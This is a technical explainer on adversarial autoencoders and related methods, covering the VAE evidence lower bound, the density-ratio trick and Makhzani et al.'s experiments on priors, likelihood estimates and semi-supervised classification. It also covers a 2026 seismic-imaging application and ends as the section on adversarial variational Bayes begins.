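# Matching latent codes to a prior with a discriminator: adversarial autoencoders and their successors

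## Autoencoders, priors and the closed-form penalty

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder maps an input x, such as an image, to a short vector z, called the code or latent representation. The decoder maps z back to an approximation of x. Training adjusts both networks to lower the reconstruction error over a dataset. Since the code has far fewer entries than the input, a low error means that the code retains most of what distinguishes one input from another.

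The decoder could also produce new images, given a distribution to draw new codes from. Researchers usually fix one in advance, most often the standard normal N(0, I), and call it the prior, p(z). Sampling from the prior and decoding then gives a generative model, provided that the training codes also follow the prior. The variational autoencoder of 2013 pushes them towards it with a penalty that has an exact formula. The adversarial autoencoder of 2015 replaces this penalty with a discriminator, a classifier trained to separate codes from samples of the prior, while the encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator misclassifies. The discriminator comes from generative adversarial networks. In *Generative Models*, Lu (2026) still treats these networks and variational autoencoders as the two cornerstone families of latent variable models.

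### Why sampling from a plain autoencoder fails

A plain autoencoder minimizes only reconstruction error, which doesn't determine where the codes lie. If the encoder multiplied every code by a thousand and the decoder divided by a thousand, the loss would stay the same. The codes may form scattered clusters with empty space between them, where the decoder's behaviour is arbitrary because it was never trained on codes from there. A region where the prior has mass but no training input has its code is called a hole.

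Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019), in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, trained a plain autoencoder, fitted a single Gaussian to its codes, and decoded samples from that Gaussian. They scored the images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images inside a pretrained image classifier; lower is better. On MNIST (handwritten digits), reconstructions of test images scored 12.95 and the samples 58.73. On CelebA (celebrity faces), the scores were 40.79 and 127.85. When they replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of ten, fitted to the same codes with no retraining, the sample scores fell to 10.66 and 45.10. So on these two datasets the decoder worked well, and the first samples were poor because the single Gaussian put much of its mass where there were no codes.

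This repair after training does not always work. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the mixture only lowered the score from 84.74 to 76.47, while reconstructions scored 30.52. This is one reason to shape the codes during training.

### The evidence lower bound

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) starts from a probabilistic model that draws a code z from the prior p(z), then draws x from a distribution p(x|z) computed by the decoder network. Ideally, training would maximize the probability of the data under this model, but p(x) is an integral over all codes, which is intractable with a neural decoder. The true posterior p(z|x), the distribution of codes that could have produced x, is intractable for the same reason, so Kingma and Welling had the encoder output an approximate posterior q(z|x).

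The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(q||p) is the average of log q(z)/p(z) over samples z from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. By Bayes' rule, log p(x) = log p(x|z) + log p(z) − log p(z|x) for any z. Adding and subtracting log q(z|x), and averaging over codes from q(z|x), gives

log p(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)||p(z)) + KL(q(z|x)||p(z|x)).

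Only the last term involves the unknown true posterior, and it cannot be negative. Dropping it leaves a quantity that never exceeds log p(x), the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)||p(z)).

The expectation rewards good reconstruction. The KL term penalizes each input's posterior for differing from the prior.

Kingma and Welling chose a standard normal prior and a Gaussian posterior with independent coordinates, whose means μⱼ and standard deviations σⱼ the encoder computes from x. For a code with J coordinates, the average of log p(z) under q(z|x) is −(J/2) log 2π − ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ²), and the average of log q(z|x) is −(J/2) log 2π − ½ Σⱼ (1 + log σⱼ²). Subtracting the former from the latter gives

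KL(q(z|x)||p(z)) = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

The μⱼ² part of the penalty pulls codes towards the origin. The rest is zero at σⱼ = 1, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit as σⱼ shrinks to zero. The expression is exact and easy to differentiate, so only the reconstruction term needs sampling. For that term, the code is computed as z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh standard normal noise, so gradients flow through μ and σ. "Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes" found that one noise sample per input was enough in its experiments, with batches of 100 inputs.

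### Three situations without a formula

The KL can sometimes be estimated without a closed form. If the prior is a mixture of ten Gaussians, for example, its density is still easy to compute, and averaging log q(z|x) − log p(z) over a few codes sampled from q(z|x) gives an unbiased estimate. This works as long as both densities are easy to compute, but in three common situations at least one is not.

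An encoder of the form z = f(x, η), where the network takes random noise η as an extra input, can produce posteriors of almost any shape. Its output distribution is what *Variational Inference using Implicit Distributions* (Huszár, 2017) calls implicit, meaning that one can sample from it exactly but its density may be intractable. Computing q(z|x) would mean accounting for every noise value that leads to z, and *Kernel Implicit Variational Inference* (2017) points out that the KL penalty needs this density.

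The KL penalty is infinite for a deterministic encoder, which puts all its probability on one point. The KL is finite only if q gives zero probability to every set to which p gives zero (*Autoencoders in Function Space*, 2024), and a continuous prior gives any single point probability zero. The Gaussian formula also goes to infinity as σⱼ goes to zero. This case matters in practice because *Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) tried deterministic, Gaussian and noise-fed encoders, found similar test likelihoods, and reported all its results with the deterministic one.

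**The prior is available only through samples.** A designer may want the codes to follow a distribution given by a simulator or a collection of examples. Makhzani and colleagues used a "swiss roll", a band of Gaussian noise wound along a spiral, and treated it purely as a source of samples. Huszár's example is image restoration, where the quantity to infer is an image and the obvious prior is the distribution of natural images. Samples are plentiful, but there is no p(z) to put in the formula.

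**The quantity of interest is the divergence of the aggregated posterior.** During training the decoder receives codes from the whole dataset, so the distribution it learns to handle is the mixture of all the posteriors:

q(z) = (1/N) Σₙ q(z|xₙ).

This mixture has to match the prior for sampling to work. Even if each component is a simple Gaussian, the KL divergence from the mixture to the prior has no closed form. The mixture's density is computable in principle, but evaluating it at one point takes a pass over all N inputs. Taking the logarithm of an average over a small batch instead gives a biased estimate of the log density.

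### What the per-input penalty contains

The ELBO penalizes each posterior separately, and generation depends on the mixture. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, worked out how the two relate. For any input and any code,

log [q(z|x)/p(z)] = log [q(z|x)/q(z)] + log [q(z)/p(z)].

Average both sides over the inputs and over the codes of each input. The left side becomes the average per-input KL. The last term depends on z alone, so its average is KL(q(z)||p(z)). The remaining term is by definition the mutual information I(x; z), the amount that a code reveals about which input it came from. So

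average KL(q(z|x)||p(z)) = KL(q(z)||p(z)) + I(x; z).

Mutual information lies between zero and log N for a dataset of N inputs, so the per-input penalty is an upper bound on the aggregate divergence. Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, give the same identity and note that the mutual information is non-negative, but mistakenly call the penalty a lower bound. Minimising the penalty pushes the mixture towards the prior, but it also pushes down the mutual information, which the decoder needs to tell inputs apart.

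Suppose a dataset has two inputs and the code is a single number. The encoder maps one input to N(−1, 0.1) and the other to N(+1, 0.1), where 0.1 is the variance, and the prior is N(0, 1). Each input's penalty is ½(1 + 0.1 − 1 − log 0.1), or about 1.20 nats. The two Gaussians hardly overlap, so a code nearly always identifies its input, and the mutual information is about log 2, or 0.69 nats. The remaining 0.51 nats or so is the aggregate divergence. More than half of the penalty therefore comes from the information the code carries about its input.

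The split between mutual information and aggregate divergence depends on the encoder. If the variance falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the penalty rises to about 4.61 nats. The mutual information stays at 0.69, and the aggregate divergence rises to 3.91. If instead the encoder takes standard normal noise η and outputs −|η| for one input and +|η| for the other, each posterior is half of a bell curve and the mixture is exactly N(0, 1). The aggregate divergence is then zero, but the per-input penalty is still 0.69 nats because the code identifies the input perfectly. No pair of Gaussian posteriors can bring the aggregate divergence to zero without losing the information about the input.

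Hoffman and Johnson measured the split in variational autoencoders on MNIST. They computed the mixture density with full passes over the 60,000 training images. All figures are in nats.

| Code dimensions | ELBO | Average per-input KL | Mutual information | Aggregate KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −129.63 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | −88.95 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | −87.45 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

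With two dimensions, the codes match the prior almost perfectly, but the model fits the data poorly. With ten or twenty, the mutual information is close to its maximum of log 60,000, about 11.0 nats, so the posteriors barely overlap, and their mixture remains 8 to 10 nats from the prior. Rosca and colleagues found far larger gaps on harder data. For one architecture on CIFAR-10, the aggregate KL was 44.7 with a simple model of pixel values and 256.7 with a more expressive one, which reconstructed better and so stored more information in the codes.

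Makhzani and colleagues had already replaced the per-input penalty with a discriminator that compares the mixture of codes from all inputs with the prior. Hoffman and Johnson thought this unnecessary, because one could keep the likelihood objective and give the model a prior with several modes, which the codes could match more easily. The first approach requires a way to compare two distributions using only samples, and the second often does too.

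### A classifier that estimates a density ratio

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, supplied the means. In their setting a generator network turns noise into images, and a discriminator D outputs the probability that an image is real. To apply the game to codes, let samples of the prior play the part of real data and let the encoder play the generator. The discriminator's weights go up the gradient of

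E over p(z) of log D(z) + E over q(z) of log(1 − D(z)),

and the encoder's weights go down it. Both expectations need only samples. Draws from the prior serve for one, and for the other it is enough to encode a batch of inputs.

The best possible discriminator against a fixed encoder follows from one line of calculus. At each point z the objective contributes p(z) log D + q(z) log(1 − D). Setting the derivative p(z)/D − q(z)/(1 − D) to zero gives

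D(z) = p(z)/(p(z) + q(z)).

The odds D/(1 − D) are then p(z)/q(z), and the logit, the logarithm of the odds, is log p(z) − log q(z). A classifier trained only on labelled samples thus gives the log density ratio of two distributions without a formula for either density. This is called the density-ratio trick. Statisticians and physicists used it before neural network researchers did, and Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, trace it through case-control studies and high-energy physics. Averaging the negative logit over codes gives KL(q(z)||p(z)), the aggregate divergence that had no formula.

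In the two-input example, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.98 at z = 0, where the prior is dense and codes are rare, and 0.28 at z = 1, where codes are about two and a half times as dense as the prior. Near the right-hand cluster, the slope of the logit is 9z − 10. An encoder update that raises the logit therefore moves codes below about 1.11 towards the origin and codes above it outwards, so the cluster spreads and its centre drifts into the gap between the clusters.

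The identity is easy to break. Its derivation assumes equal numbers of samples from both sides. If a fraction π of them comes from the prior, the odds must be multiplied by (1 − π)/π, as Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan show. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical evidence that classifier-based ratios can be severely biased when sample sizes differ or the two distributions barely overlap. Changing the loss also breaks the identity. *DiVeR* (2026), which ranks candidate actions for robot-control models, derives the same logit from a classifier that separates successful from failed behaviour, but treats the output as a ranking score rather than a ratio once the loss weights examples unequally. Even when these conditions hold, a network of limited size trained on limited data only approximates the ideal D.

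The density-ratio trick can also be combined with the closed-form KL. *Variational Autoencoder with Implicit Optimal Priors* (2018) uses the aggregated posterior q(z) as the prior, the choice that maximizes the ELBO, so it needs KL(q(z|x)||q(z)). This equals the closed-form KL from q(z|x) to N(0, I) minus the average of log q(z)/N(z; 0, I) over codes from q(z|x). The closed form covers the part that is large in high dimensions, so the classifier only has to estimate the low-dimensional ratio between q(z) and a standard normal.

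In the original game, with the ideal discriminator, the encoder lowers the Jensen-Shannon divergence JS(p, q) rather than the KL. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the objective then equals −log 4 + 2 JS(p, q), where JS is the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to their equal mixture. JS is symmetric, and because it never exceeds log 2, it stays finite for a deterministic encoder, where the KL is infinite. Training the encoder on the negative logit lowers the KL instead.

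Training the discriminator to its optimum after every generator update would take too much computation, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternated k discriminator updates with one generator update, and used k = 1. They argued that the discriminator stays near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly enough. Early in training, the discriminator rejects poor samples with near certainty, so log(1 − D) flattens and the generator gets almost no gradient. They therefore trained the generator to maximize log D instead, which keeps the same fixed point and gives much stronger gradients at that stage.

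## The adversarial autoencoder of 2015

In the adversarial autoencoder of Makhzani and colleagues, the encoder compresses inputs for the decoder and also acts as the generator in adversarial training. In the original generative adversarial network, the generator has to imitate the images themselves. Here it only has to produce vectors of perhaps 8 or 20 numbers that follow a simple distribution, and the model learns to reproduce the images by minimizing the reconstruction error.

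### One minibatch

In the MNIST likelihood experiments, the encoder, decoder and discriminator each had two layers of 1,000 units, and each minibatch held 100 images. Training involves three updates per minibatch.

The reconstruction update moves the encoder and the decoder down the gradient of the reconstruction error, where zₙ is the code of image xₙ:

L_rec = (1/N) Σₙ ‖xₙ − Dec(zₙ)‖².

The discriminator update changes only the discriminator. It receives N fresh samples z̃ₙ of the prior with label 1 and the N codes with label 0, and it lowers the usual classification loss:

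L_dis = −(1/N) Σₙ log D(z̃ₙ) − (1/N) Σₙ log(1 − D(zₙ)).

The encoder update holds the discriminator's weights fixed and changes the encoder so that D gives its codes higher outputs. Makhzani and colleagues described this step in words, and later papers wrote the loss in two ways. Creswell and Bharath (2017), in *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders*, minimize the average of log(1 − D(zₙ)). Roy, Zhao and Curtis (2026), in *Bayesian Inversion Beyond the Generator's Range*, minimize the average of −log D(zₙ). Both losses push codes in the same direction, but the second has the stronger early gradients that Goodfellow and colleagues wanted. If s is the discriminator's logit, the derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, and that of −log D is −(1 − D). For a code with D = 0.02, which the discriminator rejects almost with certainty, these derivatives are −0.02 and −0.98, so the gradient of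 −log D is 49 times larger.

When the codes follow the prior exactly, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, its gradient vanishes, and only the reconstruction error still trains the encoder. The penalty of a variational autoencoder (VAE) does not vanish at that point. In the earlier example of two half-normal posteriors, the per-input KL stayed at 0.69 nats. The adversarial version, however, gives up the VAE's bound on log p(x). *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2017) notes that its objective has no clear link to log-likelihood and justifies it with optimal transport instead.

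Training never combines the three losses into a weighted sum, so the balance between reconstruction and matching depends on the step sizes. In the semi-supervised MNIST experiments, Makhzani and colleagues started the reconstruction updates at a learning rate of 0.01 with momentum 0.9, and the adversarial updates at 0.1 with momentum 0.1. Under a steady gradient, momentum m multiplies the step by 1/(1 − m), so the effective starting rates were nearly equal, at 0.1 and 0.11.

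Other settings can keep the codes from matching the prior. Creswell and Bharath trained on faces with 200-dimensional codes and found that low momentum gave blurrier images, while high momentum kept the network from converging. When they switched to the Adam optimizer on the same data, the codes grew very large and no longer followed the prior.

### The encoder and the size of the code

The discriminator needs only samples, so it works with deterministic, Gaussian and noise-fed encoders alike. Makhzani and colleagues expected trouble from the deterministic encoder, where all the randomness in q(z) comes from the choice of input. It maps a finite training set to finitely many points, so q(z) might not be smooth, whereas noise would blur the points together. They kept the deterministic encoder because the other two did no better after an extensive search over settings. They gave no figures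 for the comparison, and their likelihood measure has serious problems, discussed below. There is still reason to expect similar results, because reconstruction always improves when an encoder adds less noise, and the discriminator penalizes low noise only if it leaves gaps in q(z) that the discriminator can detect. A Gaussian encoder may therefore drift towards a deterministic one.

The choice of encoder constrains the size of the code. For a deterministic encoder, Makhzani and colleagues recommended a code size close to the intrinsic dimension of the data, meaning 5 to 8 dimensions for MNIST and 10 to 20 for images of faces or house numbers. For much larger codes, such as 1,000 dimensions, they recommended a Gaussian encoder, though discriminators later proved unreliable at that size.

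In *MaskAAE*, Mondal, Singla and colleagues (2019) proved a condition on the number of code dimensions. They assume that each data point comes from drawing n hidden variables and passing them through a function with bounded slope, and that no such function of fewer variables could produce the same data. Under these assumptions, a deterministic autoencoder with m code dimensions can both reconstruct the data and match the prior only if m = n.

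If the code dimension m is smaller than the number of hidden variables n, the decoder would cover the data using fewer than n variables, which the assumption rules out. If m is larger, we can divide the n-dimensional cube of hidden variables into Kⁿ cells, each about 1/K wide. The encoder maps each cell into a ball with a volume of at most a constant times 1/Kᵐ, so all the codes fit into a volume proportional to Kⁿ⁻ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as K grows. The codes therefore occupy zero volume, and a Gaussian prior gives any such set probability zero.

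Taken literally, the theorem would apply whatever m is, because any finite set of codes also has zero volume. But a discriminator of limited size cannot distinguish individual points, and its ability to detect an extra dimension in which the codes never vary is a matter of degree. Mondal and colleagues also trained Wasserstein autoencoders, which are closely related to adversarial autoencoders, on synthetic data with 8 and 16 true dimensions and on MNIST. In each case, the FID of generated samples fell and then rose as the code grew, with the best images at an intermediate size.

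### Priors known only through samples

Because the method needs only samples from the prior, Makhzani and colleagues could try three different priors on two-dimensional codes of MNIST digits: a single Gaussian, a mixture of ten Gaussians, and a swiss roll.

The density of the swiss roll at a given z is an integral over all positions on the spiral. In two dimensions a computer could easily approximate that integral, so the swiss roll illustrates the advantage but doesn't need it. The advantage matters more for a prior such as Huszár's natural images, whose density has no usable formula.

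The discriminator compares the overall distribution of codes with the prior, so it doesn't control which digit goes where. With the ten-Gaussian prior, an encoder could fill every component correctly and still spread the images of a single digit over several of them. Makhzani and colleagues tied components to digits by also giving the discriminator a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the class and zeros elsewhere. The vector marks the component that produced a sample from the prior, or the digit in the image that produced a code.

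The best discriminator now depends on both z and the class y, and its logit is

log p(z|y) − log q(z|y) + log [p(y)/q(y)].

The last term doesn't depend on z, so it doesn't affect the direction in which codes move, even if some digits are more common in the data than their components are in the prior. The encoder therefore moves the codes of each digit towards that digit's own component. An eleventh position in the vector stands for "label unknown". For unlabelled images, the prior samples come from the full mixture, and the encoder can put the code in any component.

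With 10,000 labelled and 40,000 unlabelled training images, each component came to hold one digit. Position within a component corresponded to handwriting style in the same way for the three digits shown, with upright writing in the upper left and slanted writing in the lower right. Makhzani and colleagues assigned the first tenth of the swiss roll's spiral to the digit 0, the next tenth to 1, and so on, so moving along the spiral produced the digits in order.

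### Holes and modes

Makhzani and colleagues claimed that a VAE leaves holes in the latent space, and that it favours the modes of the prior whereas the adversarial autoencoder matches the whole distribution. They based both claims on scatter plots of two-dimensional codes of held-out digits. With a single Gaussian prior, the adversarial autoencoder's codes filled the plane with sharp borders between digits, while the codes of a VAE with the same architecture roughly matched the Gaussian's outline but left several local regions empty. With a ten-Gaussian prior, the adversarial autoencoder's codes matched the mixture, while the VAE's codes differed from it systematically.

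Their explanation splits the average per-input KL into the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(z) over all codes, minus the average entropy of the posteriors. Minimizing the cross-entropy alone would indeed put every code at the highest peak of the prior. But the entropy term favors wide posteriors, and the sum of the two terms never falls below KL(q(z)‖p(z)), which is zero only when the codes match the whole prior. The VAE's objective as a whole therefore does not favor peaks. As Hoffman and Johnson's decomposition shows, it deviates from matching the prior because it also penalizes the information in the code.

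The adversarial objective doesn't heavily penalize a missing mode either. If the prior has ten equal, well-separated components and the codes fill nine of them perfectly, the KL divergence from codes to prior is log(10/9), or 0.105 nats. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which an ideal discriminator measures, is 0.036 nats out of a maximum of 0.693. Adversarial training is notorious for dropping modes. If the adversarial autoencoder matched its ten Gaussians better, the definition of its objective doesn't explain why.

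The claim about holes holds up better, with some qualifications. On MNIST, Hoffman and Johnson's VAE with two-dimensional codes ended with a KL divergence from codes to prior of only 0.21 nats. If the codes avoid a region with prior probability ε, this divergence is at least −log(1 − ε). Setting that bound to 0.21 gives ε ≈ 0.19, so a divergence of this size could still leave empty regions that cover up to 19% of the prior. Plots can also exaggerate the holes. A VAE's code for an image is a small cloud, and plotting only the centres shows gaps that the noise fills during training.

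Roy and colleagues tested the claim again with a one-dimensional code. They drew 100,000 points from a curve in the plane and trained a VAE and an adversarial autoencoder on them. The VAE's codes bunched into five dense regions with gaps between them, while the adversarial codes followed a continuous Gaussian more closely. Because of the gaps, the VAE mapped points from a whole neighbourhood to one small stretch of the curve.

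A VAE with a smaller weight on the KL term largely removed the problem. This fits the decomposition, because a smaller weight reduces the penalty on codes that distinguish neighbouring points. The holes do occur, but in this example they came from the strength of the penalty, and tuning that weight was an alternative to adding a discriminator.

When codes have too many dimensions to plot, comparing two ways of sampling can show whether they match the prior. If the codes follow N(0, I), a mixture of Gaussians fitted to them will be nearly the same distribution, and images decoded from either should have about the same FID. Chadebec, Vincent and Allassonnière (2022) ran both samplers on an adversarial autoencoder with 256-dimensional codes for CIFAR-10, as part of *Pythae*, a software library with a benchmark of 19 generative autoencoders. With convolutional networks, samples from the prior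 had an FID of 139.9 and samples from a fitted mixture of ten Gaussians had 92.1, so the codes had evidently not matched the prior.

The two scores may come from different networks, because Chadebec and colleagues reported the best of ten trained configurations for each sampler. They also warn against using the benchmark as a ranking, since their search over settings was small. Still, a gap of 48 points would be hard to explain if adversarial training had matched the codes to the whole prior.

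### Likelihood scores

An adversarial autoencoder has no formula for the probability of an image, so Makhzani and colleagues estimated it from samples with a Parzen window, following the procedure in Goodfellow and colleagues' original GAN paper. They generated 10,000 images, centred a Gaussian on each one, and computed the average log density of the test images under this mixture. They chose the width of the Gaussians by cross-validation. The prior was a Gaussian with 8 dimensions and a standard deviation of 5 for MNIST, and one with 15 dimensions and a standard deviation of 10 for the Toronto Face Dataset.

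On MNIST, the adversarial autoencoder scored 340 nats and a generative adversarial network (GAN) scored 225. On faces, they scored 2,252 and 2,057, respectively. With ten million samples instead of 10,000, the MNIST scores rose to 427 and 386. The autoencoder's lead over the GAN shrank from 115 nats to 41, which suggests that much of the original gap came from the estimator.

Makhzani and colleagues warned that such metrics are "deeply flawed" and cited *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015). Theis and colleagues had scored two further sets of images on MNIST. One contained real training images. The other contained the averages of 10,000 clusters of training images, found with the k-means algorithm and treated as if a model had generated them. The table lists these scores with three from Makhzani and colleagues, including one for a method that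 fits a distribution to the codes of a trained autoencoder by matching moments.

| Images scored | Parzen estimate on MNIST, 10,000 samples (nats) |
|---|---|
| GAN | 225 |
| Real training images | 243 |
| Moment matching on autoencoder codes | 282 |
| k-means averages | 313 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 340 |

Blurry averages of digits score higher than real digits, even though the k-means "model" that produces them can generate only 10,000 fixed images and has a true log-likelihood of minus infinity. This is probably because an average of similar digits is closer, pixel by pixel, to an unseen digit than another real digit is. An autoencoder trained on squared error also tends to produce averages of plausible images, so its score is probably inflated for the same reason. A score of 340, almost 100 nats above real data, is therefore no evidence that the adversarial autoencoder captured the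 distribution of digits.

Theis and colleagues found that even for a Gaussian fitted to image patches of 6 by 6 pixels, the Parzen estimate would need an infeasible number of samples to come near the true value. A later review, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), reports that annealed importance sampling, which estimates likelihood through a chain of intermediate distributions, is about two orders of magnitude more accurate than the Parzen estimate.

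Makhzani and colleagues also displayed generated images beside their nearest training images, to check that the network had not memorized the data. This check is weak too. Theis and colleagues found that shifting small photographs by two pixels, a change people hardly notice, was enough to change which training image was nearest.

### Classification and clustering

Classification error rates are a sounder measure. For these experiments, Makhzani and colleagues split the encoder's output into y, a vector of ten class probabilities, and z, a continuous code for style. The decoder receives both. One discriminator compares y with random one-hot vectors, and another compares z with samples from a Gaussian. Whenever a minibatch has labels, a further update trains the encoder to predict them with y.

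The discriminator on y makes unlabelled images useful. To fool it, y has to be close to a one-hot vector for each image, and the ten classes have to appear about equally often over the whole dataset. A few labels per class can then determine which digit each class represents.

The table gives test error in percent, from the 2016 revision of the paper. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. The baseline is an ordinary neural network, and the VAE is a two-stage model designed to learn from few labels.

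| Method | MNIST, 100 labels | MNIST, 1,000 labels | MNIST, all labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 25.80 | 8.73 | 1.25 | 47.50 |
| VAE | 3.33 | 2.40 | 0.96 | 36.02 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 1.90 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 17.70 |
| Ladder network | 1.06 | 0.84 | 0.57 | – |
| Auxiliary deep generative model | 0.96 | – | – | 16.61 |

The adversarial autoencoder clearly beat the VAE, with half the VAE's error on SVHN. On MNIST it did worse than two contemporary methods, with about twice the error of the best one at 100 labels, but on SVHN it came close to the best result. Training was slow. On MNIST with 100 labels, the error fell from 16.50% after one epoch (one pass through the data) to 3.40% after 50, 2.21% after 500 and 1.80% after 5,000. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations inside a network, made no difference on MNIST but was crucial on SVHN.

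It's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the discriminators, because the baseline also had no decoder and no unlabelled images to learn from.

For clustering, Makhzani and colleagues trained without labels and gave y 16 or 30 possible values. They then gave each cluster the label of the validation image that the network assigned to it most confidently. The test error, measured as the share of images whose cluster had the wrong label, was 9.55% with 16 clusters and 4.10% with 30. CatGAN had reached 9.70% with 20. The clusters followed visible features of the writing, separating slanted 1s from upright 1s and 2s with a loop from 2s without one.

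The fall in error from 9.55% to 4.10% may come from using more clusters rather than from better recognition of digits. Finer clusters are easier to keep pure, and each one receives its own label, so the model with 30 clusters used nearly twice as many labels. Results also varied widely between runs, by ±2.05 and ±1.13 points.

Makhzani and colleagues also used the method to map data in two dimensions. They gave each class a learned position and added a two-dimensional style code to it. The error was 6.08% with 100 labels and 4.20% with 1,000, roughly three times that of the model without the two-dimensional restriction.

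### Seismic imaging in 2026

Some later users have wanted the adversarial autoencoder's regular code space more than its generated images. Heaney, Wolffs and colleagues (2022), in *An AI-based Domain-Decomposition Non-Intrusive Reduced-Order Model for Extended Domains*, modelled air and water flowing through a pipe. They compressed simulations into a few variables per section of pipe and trained a network to predict how these variables change over time. Such predictors can diverge once the variables stray outside their training range. Heaney and colleagues therefore adapted the adversarial autoencoder into a predictor, expecting a code space without gaps to keep its output realistic. They trained it on simulations of a 10-metre pipe and applied it to a 98-metre pipe.

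Roy and colleagues, in October 2026, used adversarial autoencoders for an inverse problem, in which one infers causes from indirect measurements. Here the unknown is a map m of the speed of seismic waves underground, and the data d are the times that waves take to travel between a few points. A known physical function f predicts the travel times from a map. Many maps fit the same few times, so the method needs prior knowledge of what geology looks like, and a decoder trained on example maps can supply it. One searches over codes instead of maps and draws samples from

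p(z|d) ∝ exp(−‖d − f(Dec(z))‖²/2σ²) · exp(−‖z‖²/2),

where σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The left factor rewards agreement with the data. The right factor is the standard normal prior on codes.

The Gaussian code space matters because of that right factor, which is correct only if the codes of the training maps follow N(0, I). Otherwise, an empty region near the origin would receive high prior probability, and a cluster of codes far from the origin would receive almost none. Unlike the swiss roll, this application uses the formula for the prior, so being able to work from samples alone brings no benefit.

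Roy and colleagues compared a VAE, an adversarial autoencoder and Creswell and Bharath's denoising adversarial autoencoder, which reconstructs a clean input from a corrupted one. Creswell and Bharath cautioned that in the simpler form of their model, the discriminator matches only the codes of corrupted inputs to the prior, so decoding a sample of the prior directly may give an image unlike the data. They recommended decoding, corrupting and re-encoding the sample at least once. Roy and colleagues decoded prior samples directly, which may have put the denoising version at some disadvantage.

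In one test, three networks trained on handwritten 7s had to reconstruct a 7-shaped map on a 10 by 10 pixel grid from six travel times. All three recovered the shape. The VAE was the most overconfident, because its samples varied too little for the size of its errors.

A more realistic test used 20-by-20-pixel slices from a simulation of sediment deposits, with 12 sources and receivers. The search over the VAE's codes returned nearly identical samples that differed from the true map by much more than they differed from one another. The adversarial and denoising versions did notably better, but in places they still missed the true map by about three standard deviations. Roy and colleagues attribute the VAE's worse results to its having learned only a limited part of the variety in the training maps.

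None of the networks could find a map outside its training range. When the true layers ran vertically and the training layers horizontally, all three returned horizontal layers with high confidence. Roy and colleagues instead propose searching over maps directly and penalizing the distance between a map and its reconstruction, α‖m − Dec(Enc(m))‖², with the strength α estimated from the data. This method recovered the vertical layers with any of the three networks and removed most of the VAE's disadvantage.

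The estimated α also measured how strongly the data supported each network. In the test with the 7, adding travel times raised α for both adversarial versions and lowered it for the VAE, as one would expect if the true map were closer to what the adversarial networks had learned.

The ranking became less clear when Roy and colleagues enlarged the codes to 128 dimensions. Searching over the codes of the adversarial and denoising networks now produced vertical layers, which fitted the data better but appeared nowhere in the training maps. The VAE still produced horizontal layers. They regard the vertical layers as hallucinations and a failure, since the networks were supposed to restrict the search to known geology.

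Mondal and colleagues' theorem suggests a cause. If the training maps vary in far fewer than 128 ways, a deterministic encoder leaves most of the code space empty, and the search can enter it. A VAE can fill a surplus dimension with noise, which its decoder learns to ignore. Consistent with this, the pixel correlations of the VAE's generated maps were similar at 8 and 128 dimensions, while the correlations for the two adversarial networks changed slightly.

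## Adversarial variational Bayes: a discriminator that sees the input as well as the code

The adversarial autoencoder accepts any encoder that produces samples, but it gives up the ELBO's bound on the likelihood. *Adversarial Variational Bayes* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) keeps the ELBO and uses a discriminator only to estimate its KL term. The encoder takes random noise ε along with the input x, so its posterior q(z|x) is implicit and has no formula. The discriminator takes x and z and learns to output log q(z|x) − log p(z), whose average over the encoder's codes for x is the KL term.

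### A classifier of pairs

The discriminator T(x, z) receives an input together with a code and outputs a logit. In half of the pairs, the code comes from the encoder applied to that same x. In the other half, it comes from the prior and has nothing to do with x. The discriminator's weights go up the gradient of

E over x of [ E over q(z|x) of log σ(T(x, z)) + E over p(z) of log(1 − σ(T(x, z))) ],

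where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns a logit into a probability. Label 1 now marks the codes rather than the prior samples, so the logit has the opposite sign from before.

For each x, this is the original game with q(z|x) in place of q(z). The ideal odds are therefore q(z|x)/p(z), and the ideal discriminator is

T*(x, z) = log q(z|x) − log p(z).

Its average over the codes of x is KL(q(z|x)||p(z)), and the ELBO becomes the average of log p(x|z) − T*(x, z).

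The encoder's weights φ affect the average of T* in two ways. They determine the codes, and they also determine T* itself, because a different encoder has a different ideal discriminator. The second effect would be very hard to compute, since T* is the outcome of a training run. Fortunately, it averages to zero. The prior does not depend on φ, so

E[∇T*] = E[∇ log q(z|x)] = ∫ q(z|x) · (∇q(z|x)/q(z|x)) dz = ∇ ∫ q(z|x) dz = ∇1 = 0.

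For a posterior N(μ, 1) and a prior N(0, 1), the optimal discriminator is T* = μz − μ²/2 and the KL is μ²/2, whose derivative is μ. If we hold T* fixed and move only the code z = μ + ε, the derivative is the slope of T* in z, which is also μ. This neglects the derivative of T* with respect to μ at fixed z, which is z − μ and averages to zero over the codes. The encoder update can therefore treat the discriminator as a fixed function.

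### Training and its guarantees

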